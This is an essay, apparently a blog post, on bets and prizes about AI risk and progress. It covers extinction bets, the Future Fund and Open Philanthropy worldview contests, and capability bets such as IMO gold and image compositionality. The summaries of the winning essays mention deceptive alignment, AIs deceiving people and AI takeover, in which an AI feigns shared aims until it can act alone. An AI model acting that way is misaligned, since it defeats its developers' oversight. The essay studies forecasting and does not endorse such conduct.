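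Another commenter described an older bet with Yudkowsky that separates the danger of AI from its date. The commenter paid him $10 in 2008, and Yudkowsky will owe $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that does not share human aims and the world survives it. Ignoring discounting, Yudkowsky expects to break even if he gives that outcome a 1% chance. He owes nothing if superintelligence never arrives, so he doesn't lose just because it is late.

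### €10,000 on the end of 2027

The stakes were about a hundred times larger in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024). Vasco Grilo had come to think that his donations would do more good for animal welfare than for reducing extinction risk, and he wanted to win more money to donate. He looked for someone very worried about AI and thought of Greg Colbourn, who believed that AGI was zero to five years away and would carry about a 90% chance of doom. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year.

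Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they will pay Grilo, or an organisation he chooses, €20,000 in January 2028, adjusted for American inflation.

Grilo compared the deal with keeping his money in shares, where it would have grown by a factor of 1.20 over the 3.67 years at a real return of 5% a year. Colbourn had promised to double the money, so Grilo calculated that the deal was better than shares if he could expect to receive at least 60% of the repayment, and he expected 90%.

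Assuming a 90% chance that Grilo is paid if people survive, he gains on average as long as the chance of doom is below 1 − 1.20/(2 × 0.9), or about 33%. His willingness to bet is therefore consistent with putting that chance at one in ten million or at 30%.

Colbourn's side is just as hard to interpret. He told commenters that he saw a 50% chance of never having to repay, and Grilo noted that Colbourn's median date for extinction was slightly after January 2028. Without discounting, this meant Colbourn expected a small loss. But he also expected his investments, which included start-ups and cryptocurrency, to more than double by the deadline if people survived. If so, *d* for him was below 0.5, and he could have made money on the bet even if he saw no chance of extinction.

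In 2026 Colbourn took a similar bet with Caplan. According to *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026), Colbourn received $250 and will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan noted that this would double his money in less than four years, a much better deal than his bet with Yudkowsky. He added that AI had advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected, so people who fear it should be even more confident of beating him.

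The table gives the pessimist's break-even probability of doom for each of the three bets, depending on the yearly return after inflation they could earn elsewhere.

| Bet | Paid first | Repaid if people survive | Length | At 0% | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky–Caplan | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 50% | 35% | 6% |
| Grilo–Colbourn | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 years | 50% | 46% | 40% |
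| Colbourn–Caplan | $250 | $500 | Under 4 years | 50% | About 46% | About 40% |

Over 13 years, the result depends more on interest rates than on any plausible disagreement about AI. The shorter bets are better evidence of what a pessimist believes, as long as the pessimist earns ordinary returns on investments and cares only about money.

### Why not go to a bank?

The economist Scott Sumner asked under Caplan's 2017 post how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. Zach Stein-Perlman made the same objection to Colbourn's bet with Grilo. He thought Colbourn could borrow €10,000 and pay back about €15,000 four years later, or around 11% a year in interest. The bet costs him about 21% a year on top of inflation.

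Colbourn replied that he had no stable income and could not get a bank loan. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise. Grilo answered that anyone who wants cash before extinction should borrow from banks until their terms become as bad as the bet's, and then take the bet too. That is sound advice for someone who can use that much money, but it means a pessimist with good credit has little reason to take the bet before borrowing from a bank.

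Caplan draws a harsher conclusion from the comparison with loans. He has never met an AI pessimist who claims to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and he thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. (The economist Basil Halperin and two co-authors had applied similar reasoning to interest rates in the whole economy.)

A point Stein-Perlman made in the discussion of Grilo's bet suggests why a sincere pessimist might not borrow. Extra cash helps only someone who would otherwise run out before the deadline. If people survive, a pessimist who spends €10,000 of their own savings ends up €10,000 poorer, plus lost returns, while one who takes the bet to spend the same amount ends up €20,000 poorer. Someone with savings who expects disaster but sees a fair chance of survival can therefore sensibly decline to borrow.

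Colbourn wanted the money for PauseAI, though, not for himself. He thought that a given sum would do PauseAI far more good in 2024 than twice as much in 2028, and might even help to prevent the disaster. That preference alone pushes *d* below 0.5. Money could also be worth less at the deadline if AI has made people rich by then.

### Will the pessimist still have the money?

When the optimist pays first, they take on all the counterparty risk, because they have to trust a pessimist who may not expect to be alive when repayment is due. One commenter on Grilo's post argued that a person who thinks extinction is almost certain should spend everything on preventing it and worry about their reputation only if people survive, which would make more sincere pessimists less likely to repay.

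Colbourn answered that he valued his reputation more than the sums involved and could sell a rental house if necessary. Grilo found the altruistic motive reassuring. He had considered that Colbourn might keep the €20,000 to fight AI risk, but he expected the danger to look much the same at the deadline as it had in 2024, so Colbourn would be no more desperate. That argument will be weaker if Colbourn is much more alarmed by the end of 2027.

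Several people who wanted to make similar bets asked for collateral. Colbourn had heard that a contract using his house as collateral would probably be unenforceable, and a contract in cryptocurrency would require him to lock up far more than he owed, in case prices fell. Collateral also defeats the purpose of the bet, because a pessimist who locks up €20,000 to receive €10,000 has €10,000 less to spend than before. As one commenter pointed out, the pessimist would do better to give PauseAI €10,000 directly. Colbourn replied that he planned to keep about half his money for the long term anyway, because he saw about a 50% chance of surviving that long.

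Colbourn also hoped that a large public bet would show how serious he was and persuade others to take the danger seriously. He would have preferred to bet against someone who dismissed it entirely. Another commenter disliked bets that people expect to lose money on but make for the attention, because they make it harder to tell what the bettors believe. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money.

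Many readers offered to join Grilo's side, some for six-figure sums, but hardly anyone offered to join Colbourn's. With so many optimists competing, a pessimist might get better terms. If Colbourn had to repay only €15,000, his break-even probability without discounting would fall from 50% to 33%.

If people are alive in January 2028, a reader who trusted both men equally beforehand should favour Grilo by about 2 to 1, because Grilo gave survival a probability of nearly 100% and Colbourn gave it about 50%. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to update towards Colbourn. The pessimist loses every extinction bet that anyone survives to settle, so even a long record of these bets could not show whether pessimists' probabilities were well calibrated.

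## Prizes for changing a funder's mind, 2022 to 2023

The Future Fund was a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It launched in February 2022 with plans to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, and had awarded $160 million by 1 September, according to Fortune (2022). Three weeks later, Nick Beckstead offered up to $1.5 million for a piece of writing that changed his mind about AI.

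He published his own probabilities for three propositions, along with the values that would trigger a prize.

| Proposition | Beckstead's probability | New value that wins $500,000 | New value that wins $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and so dies out or loses most of its future potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
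| AGI arrives by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | Not offered |

Beckstead set the thresholds far from his own figures because large changes would have clearer consequences for the fund's work and be easier to recognise. The fund could choose to pay intermediate sums for intermediate changes.

Entrants could also win without crossing a threshold. The fund offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the three questions, and the same for a standard critique of its position. It guaranteed $50,000 each to the three most informative entries and $15,000 each to three to ten others, so it would pay at least $195,000 even if nobody changed Beckstead's mind.

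The superforecaster panel was meant for entrants who doubted that the fund could judge its own beliefs fairly. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, would choose the panel, which would review some of the most upvoted or nominated entries. If the panel thought an entry deserved a large prize that the fund had refused it, the fund would pay $200,000 or more, to at most one entrant per question. This was a concession, because the fund would be paying for an argument it did not accept. But an entrant who deserved $1.5 million might get only 13% of it, and the panel would not review entries that nobody had noticed.

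### What a bit of persuasion was worth

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing these prizes. Moving someone from 11% to 1% takes much stronger evidence than moving them from 55% to 45%, although both are changes of ten points. A better measure uses the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and counts each doubling or halving of the odds as one bit. The number of bits between an old probability *p* and a new one *q* is the size of

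log₂[*q*/(1 − *q*)] − log₂[*p*/(1 − *p*)]

Beckstead's 20% for AGI by 2043 is the same as odds of 1 to 4. Suppose an entrant shows him one bit of evidence, meaning evidence that is twice as likely to turn up if AGI is coming by then as if it is not. His odds should become 1 to 2, or 33%. A second, unrelated piece of evidence of the same strength should take him to even odds, or 50%.

The table applies this to the four prizes for AGI by 2043. The last column gives the maximum chance that a well-calibrated judge who starts at 20% will ever reach the value needed for each prize.

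| New probability | Bits from 20% | Prize | Price per bit | Highest chance of getting there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.0 | $1.5 million | $498,000 | 82% |
| 10% | 1.17 | $500,000 | $427,000 | 89% |
| 45% | 1.71 | $500,000 | $292,000 | 44% |
| 75% | 3.58 | $1.5 million | $418,000 | 27% |

The fund was offering about 46% more per bit for a move down to 10% than for a move up to 45%, so an entrant with no strong opinion who just wanted $500,000 should have argued that AGI was further away.

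### Why 75% was so hard to reach

If Beckstead expected future evidence to raise his probability on average, he should have raised it already. The average of all the values he might end up with, weighted by how likely each one is, therefore has to equal his present 20%. Let *r* be the chance that he ever reaches 75%. In all other cases his probability cannot fall below zero, so

0.20 ≥ *r* × 0.75, and *r* is at most 0.20/0.75, or 27%

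The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose analysis of AI risk Beckstead found largely reasonable, explained this limit in a 2023 essay. He argued that people should never see more than a 50% chance that their probability for something will later double, or more than a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold.

Even 27% is a high estimate, because it assumes that Beckstead's probability drops to zero whenever it fails to reach 75%. If weak arguments for early AGI would instead leave it at 15%, the chance of reaching 75% falls to 0.05/0.60, or about 8%. That 8% covers the combined effect of all the entries and anything else he learns. With a hundred equally good entrants, each would have less than a one in a thousand chance of winning the $1.5 million, worth $1,250 on average.

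For downward moves, the same calculation uses the 80% chance that AGI does not arrive by 2043. Dividing this by 97% gives an upper limit of 82% on the chance that Beckstead's estimate falls to 3%, which rules out very little. It is more informative to assume that evidence keeps arriving until his estimate reaches either 10% or 45%. For his average estimate to stay at 20%, he has to reach 10% first 71% of the time. He should therefore have expected to pay the $500,000 prize for lowering his estimate to 10% two and a half times as often as the prize for raising it to 45%.

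An entrant who disagrees with the judge can reasonably hope for better odds. Someone who is nearly sure that AGI will arrive by 2043 should expect good evidence to raise a calibrated judge's estimate. Greg Colbourn, who later took the €10,000 extinction bet, thought Beckstead's 15% for a disaster should be at least 35% and probably above 75%, and that somebody ought to win a prize for showing this. Beckstead's 15% implied at most a 20% chance that he would ever reach 75%. Colbourn could accept this figure and still expect a win, but only if the evidence already existed and someone could get it into an essay within three months.

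The limit also means that an unclaimed prize would have been only weak evidence that the fund was right, since a calibrated fund should have expected to keep its $1.5 million. Yonatan Cale, a commenter, expected entrants to attack arguments that the fund did not hold, and worried that the fund would then treat the lack of a winner as "pretty strong evidence we are correct." Cale also offered up to $100 to anyone who could bring his much gloomier views into line with the fund's.

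### Thresholds or payment by the bit

In the comments under the Future Fund announcement, the forecaster Nuño Sempere proposed paying a fixed sum for each bit by which an entry moved an estimate. Suppose one entry moves Beckstead from 20% to 35%, which is 1.1 bits, and a later entry moves him from 35% to 45%, another 0.6 bits. With a threshold at 45%, the later author could collect $500,000 and the earlier one nothing. At $292,000 per bit, the earlier author would get about $324,000 and the later one about $176,000. The rules did let the fund split a prize between entries that together triggered it, but only at the fund's discretion.

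Sempere also pointed out that most people would rather be guaranteed a tenth of a prize than have a one in ten chance of winning all of it. Thresholds encourage one-sided advocacy, because someone who has found evidence in both directions will publish only the evidence that moves the judge closer to awarding a prize. Paying for every shift would reward them for publishing both kinds.

That last advantage depends on the fund paying for each shift separately, which an author could exploit. He could raise the judge's probability by one bit in one essay, lower it by one bit in the next, and be paid for two bits even though the judge ended up where he started. Paying only for the overall change would prevent this, but it would again give authors a reason to hide contrary evidence.

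Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that small changes in probability are worth much less to a funder than a flat rate implies, because the value of a change grows with the square of its size. He imagined a funder that thinks early and late AGI equally likely and splits its budget evenly between projects suited to each. If the probability of early AGI rises to 51%, the funder moves 1% of its budget, and each dollar it moves does about 1% more good. At 60%, it moves 10% of its budget, and each of those dollars does about 10% more good, so the total benefit is about a hundred times as large. Lukas Finnveden noted that the example assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of spending on a type of project adds the same benefit.

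The fund's actual prizes fell between the two proposals. In percentage points, a rise from 20% to 75% is 2.2 times as large as a rise from 20% to 45%. If the smaller rise earns $500,000, the larger one would earn $1.1 million if prizes were proportional to the rise, and $2.4 million if they were proportional to the square of the rise. The fund offered $1.5 million for the larger rise.

Finnveden added that someone who thinks the funder is wrong will value small changes in the funder's view far more than the funder does. Suppose the funder is at 50% and an outside donor is at 60%. Because the donor thinks the funder's money is badly misallocated, Finnveden guessed that the donor would value the first percentage point of movement towards 60% perhaps ten times as much as the funder would. On Cotton-Barratt's assumptions, the figure is about 19 times. This suggests that donors who disagree with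 a funder have more reason than the funder to pay for modest corrections.

Sempere accepted that large changes might be much more valuable, but he distinguished what the fund would value most from what it should reward. He thought that paying people to provide information was less likely to have odd side effects than paying them to change minds. I think the loophole above shows that the two are hard to separate when the only measure of information is how much someone changes their mind.

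### Writing for a reader whose reasons are unclear

Beckstead asked readers to predict why the contest might fail. One commenter, Habryka, had started writing a case for higher risk but felt stuck because he did not know Beckstead's cruxes, the points on which Beckstead's conclusion depended. They had probably read the same arguments, so the disagreement had to come from something else, which Habryka could not identify. Beckstead referred him to Carlsmith's analysis, which gives a probability for each premise of the argument for disaster, and said he would probably change his view if someone showed that these should be much higher or lower. That was useful guidance on the risk question, but his 20% probability of AGI by 2043 rested on a blend of rough considerations, which gave entrants fewer specific claims to dispute.

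The blogger nostalgebraist thought the fund should first explain why earlier criticism had not changed its mind. Open Philanthropy, another large funder of work on AI risk, had commissioned outside experts to review several of the reports that Beckstead relied on. Some disagreed strongly. The economist Dietrich Vollrath, for example, put the probability of explosive economic growth at roughly zero. Tom Davidson, who wrote two of the reports, replied that he had published a response to every review, and that some reviewers had objected to how precise his numbers were without saying whether they were too high or too low. His responses may have been good, but entrants still had to guess what kind of criticism would succeed where experts had failed.

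Linch, another commenter, thought three months was enough for people who already had a counterargument, but not for people who would have to develop one. The fund also warned that it would not read every entry and would rely partly on people it trusted to choose which ones to take seriously. Another commenter, Finngoeslong, asked that an intern spend at least ten minutes on each entry. He said that in a recent Open Philanthropy contest where the judges had read everything, half the winners had attracted almost no upvotes or comments.

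Several people complained about what the prize left out. Beckstead had written that the fund might be right about AI in general but focusing on entirely the wrong aspects of it. Michael Dickens pointed out that somebody who proved this could not win any of the prizes for moving a probability. He also thought it would be very hard to lower the 15% to 1.5%, but much easier to get a tenfold change in the fund's estimate of how much money it would take to make AI safe, which would have the same effect on how much good a dollar does. Beckstead answered that the prize was an experiment, and that he had wanted to start with something the fund could explain and judge fairly cleanly.

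Grant Fleming found a conflict between the prize and the fund's ban on rewarding dangerous information. One of the better arguments for late AGI is that current systems lack some essential component that researchers are ignoring. To make that argument properly, an entrant would have to describe the component, and the fund might then disqualify the essay for telling people how to build AGI.

Another commenter, Pablo, suggested also paying for arguments that made the fund more confident in its existing numbers, since greater confidence could change its decisions too. Beckstead thought this would complicate the rules, and that seeing the best opposing arguments would test his views anyway. People with views similar to the fund's could still compete for the $200,000 standard-reference prize.

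### The bankruptcy

The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, six weeks before the deadline (Fortune, 2022). Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues said they could no longer process grants and had fundamental questions about the integrity of the business that funded them. They expected the fund to fail to honour many grants it had already promised. After FTX filed for bankruptcy, Beckstead added a note to the prize announcement saying it now seemed very unlikely that anyone would pay the prizes.

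The entrants had worried about whether the judge would be fair, and the fund had arranged a panel partly to reassure them, but nobody had planned for the money disappearing. The fund could have reduced this risk by depositing at least the guaranteed $195,000 with a third party, as bettors do on Long Bets.

Open Philanthropy (2022), since renamed Coefficient Giving, promised on 21 November to run its own contest the following year. It did not want people's effort to go to waste, and it expected that entrants could easily adapt their essays.

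### A smaller prize with a hidden panel

The new contest opened in March 2023. Open Philanthropy (2023) dropped the question about 2100 and kept the other two, on AGI by 2043 and the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. It offered two prizes of $50,000, two of $37,500 and two of $25,000, for a total of $225,000. It described these prizes as much smaller than the Future Fund's. That was true of the largest prizes, but the total was more than the Future Fund had guaranteed, and Open Philanthropy would pay it regardless of how much the judges changed their probabilities.

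The judges were anonymous, to stop entrants from tailoring their essays to one person's beliefs. This addressed Guy Raveh's complaint that it was strange to spend so much on persuading Beckstead alone. But it made the problem of unknown cruxes worse, because entrants, unlike Habryka, did not know whom they needed to persuade. Open Philanthropy did publish the range of the judges' probabilities, which was about 10% to about 45% for AGI by 2043 and about 5% to about 50% for catastrophe.

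The judges' range for AGI exactly matches the Future Fund's two $500,000 thresholds. Beckstead had in effect offered $500,000 to anyone who could persuade him of a view that some of Open Philanthropy's judges already held. On catastrophe, the judges' range was even wider than his thresholds of 7% and 35%. Although the judges had read much of the same literature, they evidently disagreed with each other by about as much as an essay had to shift Beckstead's view to win the prize.

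Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* (2023) replaced the thresholds with scores out of ten. Judges scored each essay on how far it changed their beliefs, weighted at 67%, and how well it clarified the underlying concepts, weighted at 33%. An essay that scored 4 for changing beliefs and 10 for clarifying concepts would get 5.98 overall, beating one that scored 6 and 5, which would get 5.67. An essay could therefore win mainly by clarifying concepts rather than by changing a judge's beliefs.

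One or two judges checked all the essays for good faith without knowing who had written them. Up to four judges then read every essay that passed and chose at least 24 finalists, and up to eight chose the winners. Entrants had eight months instead of three, because anything first published after the Future Fund's announcement on 23 September 2022 was eligible until the end of May 2023.

Open Philanthropy did not use a superforecaster panel or any other outside judges. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in the comments that a foundation offering a scientific prize would normally put only one or two of its own people on the panel, and that judges who held similar views were likely to confirm them when assessing challenges. The organiser shared his concern about groupthink and had considered outside judges, but decided against them because Open Philanthropy wanted essays that would update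 its own thinking, and an outsider would find it harder to represent its point of view.

Both were right, but about different aims. An outside panel would be better at finding the strongest argument, but a funder gains little from an argument that persuades only the outsiders. The Future Fund's design had served both aims by letting the fund judge first and paying a smaller prize if the panel disagreed. It would also have made their disagreements public, which Open Philanthropy's contest could not do.

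### Six winners

Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest drew 135 entries. Good Ventures' grant record, *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023), dates the $225,000 award to August 2023. Jason Schukraft named the winners at the end of September in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023).

One of the two first prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that investors do not expect transformative AI within 30 years. People who expect AI to either make them very rich or kill them have less reason to save, so real interest rates should be high if investors believe that such AI is close. Rates were not high, so either investors were wrong or the AI was not coming soon.

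This was the most disputed of the winning essays. Daniel Eth thought it obvious, even without looking at interest rates, that investors were not expecting AGI. Matthew Barnett saw value in testing even an obvious claim, but doubted the test because excitement about AI could also make people keener to invest and so push rates down. Ted Sanders, who had also entered the contest, defended the basic idea that people with a lot of money at stake provide some evidence. His own essay had argued that a 10% chance of capturing 10% of the gains from ten years in which AI doubles the world economy would be worth about $10 trillion to a company, and that AI companies were not spending or hiring on anything like that scale. But this shows only that the companies did not expect such an outcome, or did not expect extra spending to help them capture the gains.

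Quintin Pope won the other first prize for an essay about the "sharp left turn", a feared moment when an AI's abilities suddenly leap ahead of the methods that keep it safe. People who fear it often point to human evolution, where abilities seem to have made a similar leap. Pope argued that humans advanced suddenly because they became able to pass substantial knowledge from one generation to the next, and that AI development has no similar step ahead of it. He also considered two ways AI abilities might still jump, and thought both manageable. A commenter, Max H, replied that the real worry is AIs clever enough to reflect on their situation and deceive people, and that even reaching that level gradually could be dangerous.

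David Wheaton won a second prize for arguing that deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims until it can safely act on its own, is less than 1% likely by default. The other second prize went to Zach Freitas-Groff, who used comparable classes of events to set starting probabilities for an AI catastrophe or takeover. He had mentioned the idea in a comment on the Future Fund's announcement the day it appeared, so his essay was probably one of those that would have been wasted without Open Philanthropy's contest.

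Michael Cohen won a third prize for arguing that AI trained to imitate people is probably no threat to humanity's existence. The last winner, Alex Bates, combined survey estimates for each step toward an AI disaster and got a much lower risk than an ordinary average would give. He used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to very low estimates. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5%, but the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to only 9%. Zach Stein-Perlman thought the essay's headline figure should have been the ordinary average, 9.7%.

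Jaime Sevilla defended the geometric mean, which has a good record in forecasting complex events, but found a worse problem in Bates's method, which treated each person's answers about different steps as unrelated. Suppose a disaster takes two steps, and half the forecasters give each step a 90% chance while the other half give each 10%. Averaging each forecaster's overall risk gives 41%. Mixing answers from different people as if they were independent gives 25%, so a method like this makes disaster look less likely than the forecasters believe.

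### Did the judges change their minds?

Five of the six winning essays were about risk and one was about dates. This disappointed Sanders, who had expected three winners on each question. According to Schukraft, the winning entries were more sceptical of AI risk than Open Philanthropy was. This did not surprise him, because the judges had been looking for the best challenges to the organisation's views.

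But an essay could also have challenged those views from the other side. Another commenter, Muireall, pointed to a losing entry by Marius Hobbhahn, who argued that a well-known model of AI progress should be adjusted to give earlier dates.

Chris Leong asked how far Open Philanthropy had updated. Schukraft replied that its staff held a range of opinions, and that even for those who had been judges, he would not interpret the essays as "collectively moving our views a ton." He gave no probabilities from before or after the contest. ShayBenMoshe then asked whether any entry had changed any judge's mind in the ways the contest rules described, and got no answer in that discussion. GiveWell, by contrast, had estimated how much one of its winning critiques would change a specific figure. The AI Futures Project's later payment of at least $250 also differs, because it is for an actual change of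 mind.

Open Philanthropy gave its strongest praise to work from outside the contest, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It called the results the best recent challenge to its views on AI and gave the institute a separate $75,000 award for the report, 50% more than either first prize. Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, but in December 2022 it had recommended grants of $6.3 million for the institute's future research. Similarly, the critique that most changed GiveWell's estimates came before GiveWell's contest opened.

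Schukraft warned readers that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays, and had sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that readers therefore couldn't tell which arguments the judges had found useful and which they had dismissed. He expected this to waste most of the entrants' and judges' work. To decide which essays to review, he set up six prediction markets, one for each essay, on whether he would be glad to have reviewed it. Guided by the markets, he wrote a response to Pope's essay and said he would probably not review four of the others.

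## Bets on what AI can do, and how they were settled

Bets on specific AI abilities have produced clearer results than Open Philanthropy's essay prizes, for which it gave no figures on how far the winning essays had moved its judges. From 2022 to 2025, people who disagreed about the pace of AI bet on olympiad medals, pictures, economics exams and mathematics papers. By December 2026, the side that had backed AI had won four of the six bets described here, and the other two were still open.

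### A gold medal, at 8% or 16%

In late 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, looked for an event on which their forecasts clearly differed. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six hard problems for school students. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

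Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but staked no money. As Christiano explained in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky would earn "1 bit of epistemic credit" if an AI won gold, because he had given this a 16% probability, twice Christiano's 8%. If no AI did, Christiano would earn log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

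Christiano also announced how the result would change his other forecasts. A gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, which is also one bit. Let *x* be his probability if no AI won gold. His expected probability had to equal the 25% he started with, so

0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × *x* = 25%, and *x* is about 24%

He therefore thought it 92% likely that the bet would teach him almost nothing about transformative AI.

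Yudkowsky and Christiano had worded the deadline differently. Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before the contest. Christiano tried to clear this up in a comment on a prediction market, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would count only complete solutions, allow 4.5 hours for each day's problems, and reject a result if a company had run a hundred systems and reported the best. He also wrote that it would not be crazy for Yudkowsky to claim victory under Yudkowsky's looser deadline, which Christiano would have given a 10% chance of being met.

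The looser deadline did not matter. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that both companies announced gold-level results in July 2025. OpenAI's system worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access, according to the company's statement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet.

OpenAI did it with a language model, which should have surprised him more than his 8% suggests. Most of that 8% came from the chance that a traditional theorem prover would get a lucky set of problems, and he had thought a language model very unlikely to solve the hardest kind.

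### Seven milestones and an early surrender

In April 2022 an online post put the chance above 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both study AI progress, thought this far too high and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven events:

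- an AI scores above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions
- a company trains one model with more than 10³⁰ calculations, or with $1 billion of computing
- an AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
- an AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on its first attempt
- an AI wins IMO gold
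- a robot reliably washes dishes and puts them away at roughly human speed
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of these would happen by the start of 2026. They also offered a version with a 2030 deadline at 3 to 1 in their favour. Anyone who accepted it would stake $3,000 to win $1,000, and would break even at a 75% chance that two or more of the events happened.

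Several readers objected that someone could fully agree with the original post and still turn down the bet, because the post had claimed only a 30% chance. The bettors replied that their milestones fell well short of AGI and so should be much more likely than AGI itself. That was a fair answer if AGI would have to be good at everything on the list, but other readers thought an AI could take over the world without ever learning to drive or wash dishes. Another reader complained that a 33% return over almost eight years was worse than an index fund.

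Nathan Helm-Burger and Tomás B. agreed terms with Barnett. A third person thought that replying "I'll take your bet" was enough, but Barnett never finalised the bet with him.

Barnett conceded in March 2023, almost three years before the earlier deadline, and Besiroglu followed that December. Both did so before it was proven that they had lost. The newly released GPT-4 had averaged 86.4% on MMLU, for example, but the bet required more than 80% in each of the benchmark's 57 subjects, and Barnett doubted that GPT-4 had reached this. He conceded because he expected to lose anyway, and thought any win would probably be on a technicality.

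In a retrospective, Barnett found fault with almost all of the milestones. MMLU scores and spending on computing were already rising fast enough to pass his thresholds in time. He estimated that about 80% of MATH problems needed only routine methods. APPS had faulty tests that sometimes passed incorrect programs, and the 100,000 miles a Tesla had to drive without a major mistake was not far by human standards. He still considered only the dishwashing robot a sound choice. Three years after the offer, AI had met the MMLU, MATH and APPS milestones, but not the ones for the robot and the Tesla.

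Losing the bet led him to move his median date for AI radically transforming human life from about 2070 to 2047. He had learned that AI would pass tests sooner than he expected, but the bet didn't settle how much passing them mattered. A reader argued that he should now accept the post's original range, which ended in 2029, but Barnett thought regulation, war or other setbacks could keep very capable software from transforming society for a long time.

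### The fox, the llama and the stained glass

DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, could draw the objects people asked for but often combined them wrongly. When the blogger Scott Alexander, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix such mistakes. A reader called Vitor thought they came from a lack of real understanding, and that fixing this would be about as hard as building a fully intelligent AI.

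In June 2022 they bet $100 each on how well the best image generator would handle five prompts three years later. Besides the fox, the prompts included a llama with a bell on its tail and a stained-glass picture of a woman with a raven on her shoulder. The AI would draw ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten was "correct in every particular". Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would judge any disagreement.

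Allowing ten attempts helped Alexander a great deal. If an AI drew each scene correctly in only 10% of attempts, it would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one success in ten attempts, and about a 77% chance of achieving this for at least three of the five prompts. Vitor realised soon afterwards that the terms were too generous, but did not try to back out.

Alexander declared victory after three months, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google's Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he counted the cat in a top hat, the llama and a farmer with a basketball as correct. He admitted to giving the farmer "a break", because a robot farmer is harder to draw convincingly. Many readers objected. Alexander withdrew his claim after staff at Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI output, checked the pictures and accepted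 only the cat.

In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), forecasters gave a 90% chance that an image model would satisfy Edwin Chen, Surge AI's founder, in 2023 and win Alexander the bet. Chen looked again in January 2024 and accepted the images for two of the five prompts. Forecasters had to predict how strict Chen would be as well as how quickly AI would improve.

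In June 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o got all five scenes right on the first attempt, so the outcome no longer depended on borderline cases. Gwern only had to decide whether a basketball in a yellowish picture was red, and accepted that it was. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander took the result as support for his view that understanding is just a deeper kind of pattern-matching.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of generative AI, accepted in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had strong grounds for claiming the bet, but disagreed that AI had mastered the general skill of building a whole from its parts. Alexander had supplied some evidence for Marcus's view himself when he gave GPT-4o a longer prompt about a fox with a newspaper, a basketball and a raven, which it did not get quite right. Vitor had made a claim about understanding in general,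 and five pictures could test it only indirectly.

### An A in labour economics

Bryan Caplan made his bet with Barnett in January 2023, shortly after ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm. He thought that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of what was promised and saw no reason to treat AI differently. Under the terms in his *AI Bet!*, Caplan has to give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice by 30 January 2029, and the AI may take each exam only once. Barnett wins $500 if it gets an A or A− on at least five of them, and otherwise Caplan wins $500.

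Barnett paid his $500 at the start and would presumably get it back with his winnings, since otherwise he could not profit. Caplan grades the exams. If Barnett thinks an exam or its grading was unfair, he can appeal to Alex Tabarrok, who can have it replaced.

GPT-4 took the same labour economics exam three months later and scored 73 out of 100, where 60 was enough for an A. Caplan admitted to "no small dismay" in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. He had expected AI to get about as many A's as B's by 2029. If each exam were a coin toss between the two grades, an AI would get at least five A's in six exams only 11% of the time, so an even-money bet against that would have looked very good to him.

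He still refused to concede, because he saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. If the exams are independent, that estimate implies the AI has about a 90% chance of getting an A on each. He also pointed out that inflation was reducing the real value of what he would have to repay, which gave him a reason to wait.

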